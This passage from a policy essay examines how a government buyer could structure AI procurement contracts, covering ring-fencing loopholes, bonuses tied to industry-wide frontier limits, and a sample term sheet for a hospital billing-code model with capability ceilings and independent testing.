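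Ring-fencing means the seller must spend its profit on an approved purpose, such as safety research. Nearly any laboratory would sign, because it can shift its other money to frontier work. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on frontier work, then earns $50 million that it must spend on safety. It can cut its own contribution to safety by $50 million and spend $950 million on frontier work, and its accounts will still show that it spent every ring-fenced dollar as the contract required. The buyer could insist that total safety spending rise by $50 million, but it can't know how much the laboratory would have spent without the contract.

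Neither version removes what the seller gains besides profit. It still gets experience, a steady customer and perhaps better terms from lenders.

### Paying only under an industry-wide rule

The last option is to pay only while a rule limits all the leading laboratories, so that none falls behind its competitors by signing. Such a rule is under discussion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposals for legislation include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI also wants shared limits.

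A small supplier can't control whether a legislature passes the rule or a large laboratory obeys it, so it would hesitate to sign a contract whose payment depended on either. Banks would also be reluctant to lend against that payment. The buyer could instead pay a basic price for the product, plus a bonus while the rule is in force.

The laboratories might then lobby for a weak rule that triggered the bonus without slowing anyone, or one that exempted internal models. To prevent this, the contract would have to state the minimum the rule must achieve and who decides whether it does. The rule might not cover foreign laboratories. The bonus would also be too small to persuade a company as large as Anthropic. Its main use would be to avoid putting more money into an industry with no limits on racing.

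### A sample contract

The health ministry can afford the first two conditions together because a hospital software company has no frontier programme to give up, so it can accept a limit on every model it builds for little extra money. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to close its frontier programme to qualify. The contract below would therefore keep most of the money out of frontier development, but it would reduce frontier work only if customers stopped buying frontier models or the supplier drew engineers and chips away from that work.

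The ministry would need outside help to write and enforce the contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate and only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, and that many agencies lack the skill to evaluate the AI they buy.

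All numbers in this term sheet are illustrative. The quality floor stays fixed, because a floor that rose every year would reward the supplier for finding a stronger model to distil.

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Fund | The ministry places $200 million in a locked account for five years. |
| Product | The model reads doctors' notes and returns billing codes. |
| Quality floor | It agrees with expert coders on at least 97 percent of 5,000 hidden records. The floor stays the same for five years. |
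| General ceiling | It scores no more than 125 on a named public index, using the version in force at signing. |
| Excluded abilities | It fails hidden tests of virology planning, hacking and unaided software work. |
| Testing | An independent tester examines the model itself and spends up to $100,000 trying to raise its abilities by fine-tuning. The model must still meet both limits. The tester repeats this every year and after any major update. |
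| Price | Hospitals pay at least $0.20 a record. The fund adds $1.50 for up to 100 million records. |
| Industry bonus | The fund adds another $0.50 a record while a law limits frontier training at all leading domestic laboratories and an independent body confirms that they comply. Unused bonus money returns to the ministry after five years. |
| Eligible sellers | Neither the seller nor any company under the same ownership trains or runs its own models above the general ceiling, including for internal use. |
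| Teacher models | The seller may distil only models that were publicly available at least two years before signing. |
| Payments to frontier companies | No more than 10 percent of the fund's payments may go to companies that train frontier models, including rent for chips. |
| Profit | The seller keeps profit of up to 15 percent of audited costs and returns the rest to the fund. The costs of training teacher models don't count. |
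| Breach or takeover | If the seller breaks the firm-wide limit, or a frontier company buys it, payments stop and the seller repays the previous two years' subsidy. |
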